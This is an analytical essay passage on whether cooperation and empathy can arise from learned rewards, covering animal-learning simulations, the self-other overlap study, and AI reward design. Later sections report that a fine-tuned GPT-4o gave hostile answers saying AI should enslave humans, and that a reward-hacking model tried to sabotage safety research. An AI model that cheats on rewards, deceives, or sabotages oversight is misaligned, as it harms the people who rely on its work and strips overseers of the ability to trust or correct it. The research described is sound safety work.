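In all these simulations the programmers fixed the reward function. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, let it evolve. Their simulated animals meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma many times. An animal that cooperates loses c and gives its partner b, with b greater than c. These payoffs determine how many offspring each animal has. The animal learns instead from the reward or punishment that its genes assign to each of the four possible outcomes.

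After each round, the animal changes the value of the act it has just chosen:

V(new) = V(old) + a × u

Here u is the reward the animal's genes assign to the outcome, and a is a learning rate that falls as the game goes on. The animal usually chooses the act with the higher value but sometimes tries the other one. A pair can settle on one outcome only if both animals find it rewarding.

Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of animal. The table gives the sign of the reward for each outcome.

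| | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Realistic** | + | − | + | 0 |
| **Other-regard** | + | + | − | − |
| **Selfish** | − | − | + | + |
| **Manipulator** | + | − | + | − |

A Realistic animal's rewards have the same signs as its payoffs. It learns to defect against Selfish partners but can learn to cooperate with other Realistic animals, so Realistic animals can always spread in a Selfish population. Other-regard animals like cooperating even when they get nothing back. Each of the other three types can invade an Other-regard population, because Other-regard animals keep giving to partners who only take. They can survive in a mixed population only alongside Realistic animals.

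When all four rewards could evolve freely, the successful reward functions mostly either made mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant, or were selfish. At low ratios of b to c, the most common type was much like Realistic, but also found mutual defection rewarding. At higher ratios, more of the other types could invade it, and it became rarer. Selfish was then the most common single type, although the animals as a whole cooperated more. When pairs played only 10 rounds, Selfish was the most common type at every ratio, because the other animals didn't have time to learn to defect against selfish partners.

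In another set of simulations, an animal's reward could depend directly on how well its partner did. On average, the animals never came to value their partner's payoff for its own sake, and tended to dislike it slightly. But once b was large enough relative to c, they evolved a reward that was greatest when both partners did well. This is a social reward in the narrow sense, since it depends on another animal's welfare, but it is conditional. It didn't make mutual cooperation more common, because the animals often failed to cooperate at the same time.

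In this model, cooperating is most likely to become rewarding in itself when partners stay together for a long time and gain a lot from each other's help. Even then, an animal that finds being exploited unpleasant soon learns to stop helping a partner that gives nothing back. The model leaves out relatives, so its results do little to explain why someone would care for a brother. Dridi and Akçay cite other work in which interactions between relatives favour rewards for another's welfare.

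The outcome also depends on the learning rule. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with b at 2 and c at 1, the value of defecting against a cooperative partner rises towards 2 and the value of cooperating only towards 1, so a Realistic animal that tried both would switch to defecting. Under Dridi and Akçay's rule, an act's value goes up every time a reward follows it. If an animal has been rewarded for cooperating over many rounds, the value of cooperating will be too high for a few profitable defections to overtake. This may be why their Realistic animals can settle on cooperation while agents that learn independently usually end up defecting.

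### What Millidge and Byrnes infer for AI

Millidge hopes that AI systems might come to care about people without anyone designing a reward for it. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he suggests that a system trained on human writing, and given goals that matter to people, might represent human experiences much as it represents its own. One reason he gives for doubt is that an AI system in a data centre would have a very different existence from someone with a single body and a brain that nobody can copy.

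Yoshida and Man's simulation makes that doubt more concrete. Their agents could read each other's expressions because both produced them in the same way. A system with no face or blood sugar couldn't use its own expressions to learn what a person's frown means.

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge proposes encouraging empathy by choosing the reward model's architecture and training data, or by editing the system's internal representations so that it represents human experiences as more similar to its own. Researchers could also present test situations during training and measure how much empathy the system shows, and towards whom.

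Byrnes thinks the reward function needs designing. He writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that he expects AI research to return to agents that learn mainly from reward, like the programs that learned to play Go. *Reward Function Design* is about which reward functions would keep such agents from seeking power ruthlessly. He points to human social instincts as apparent evidence that these reward functions exist.

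That evidence depends on Byrnes's account of people. If kindness came mostly from good treatment and fair institutions, as the commenter and Barnett suggest, engineers could learn from kind people that a good environment works, but not much about rewards. The simulations partly support Byrnes, because the agents that learned to cooperate for points did so only with partners who could affect them. An AI system much more powerful than the people around it might have little to gain from their cooperation.

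A social reward could also go wrong. *Social drives 1* points out that someone who cares about your happiness can be manipulated by the emotions you display, and that sympathy can lead people to give others what they would like themselves. An AI system rewarded when people appeared happy might be easy to fool, or might prefer people who merely looked happy.

### Making self and other look alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried to create the overlap that Millidge describes. They gave language models pairs of similar prompts, one about the model and one about someone else, and trained the models to respond to both with more similar internal activity.

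In the test, each model was told that a burglar wanted to steal the more valuable of two objects, and was asked which room it would send him to. An answer counted as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the less valuable object. After the training, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion.

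These changes are large, but they concern honesty more than kindness, since the honest answer helps a burglar. A model that confused its own aims with the burglar's might also name the valuable object's room because it would go there itself.

The training also forced the overlap on the models, and Byrnes objects that further learning would remove it. To test this, researchers would have to keep rewarding a model for outcomes that benefit only itself and see whether it learned to distinguish itself from the burglar again.

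### Narrow training with wide effects

Training on a narrow task can also change how language models treat people. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that only showed an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. When asked a selected set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. This didn't happen with a model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

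Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a related result later that year. A model they trained on programming tasks learned to get rewards by cheating. It then also behaved worse in other settings, for instance by trying to sabotage AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehavior.

The rewards in that experiment had nothing to do with anyone's welfare, yet they changed how the model treated people. This is weaker evidence than it seems that social motives can grow out of non-social rewards, because both experiments suggest that the apparent meaning of an act mattered more than the act itself. The same insecure code led to hostility when it looked like a betrayal of the user, but not when it looked like help with a class. A learner with no information about people would have no basis for connecting bad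 code with malice, but these models had been trained on a great deal of writing by people who make that connection.

For the same reason, a kind language model wouldn't show that kindness can develop without a social reward. The people who wrote its training text had whatever social rewards humans are born with, and the model may be imitating the behaviour those rewards produced. Companies also usually train their models on people's judgements of which answers are better, so human approval helps determine the model's rewards. Training on human writing doesn't guarantee that a model will cooperate, however. The agents that settled into mutual defection in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* were language models, and they had learned to defect by playing for their own points.
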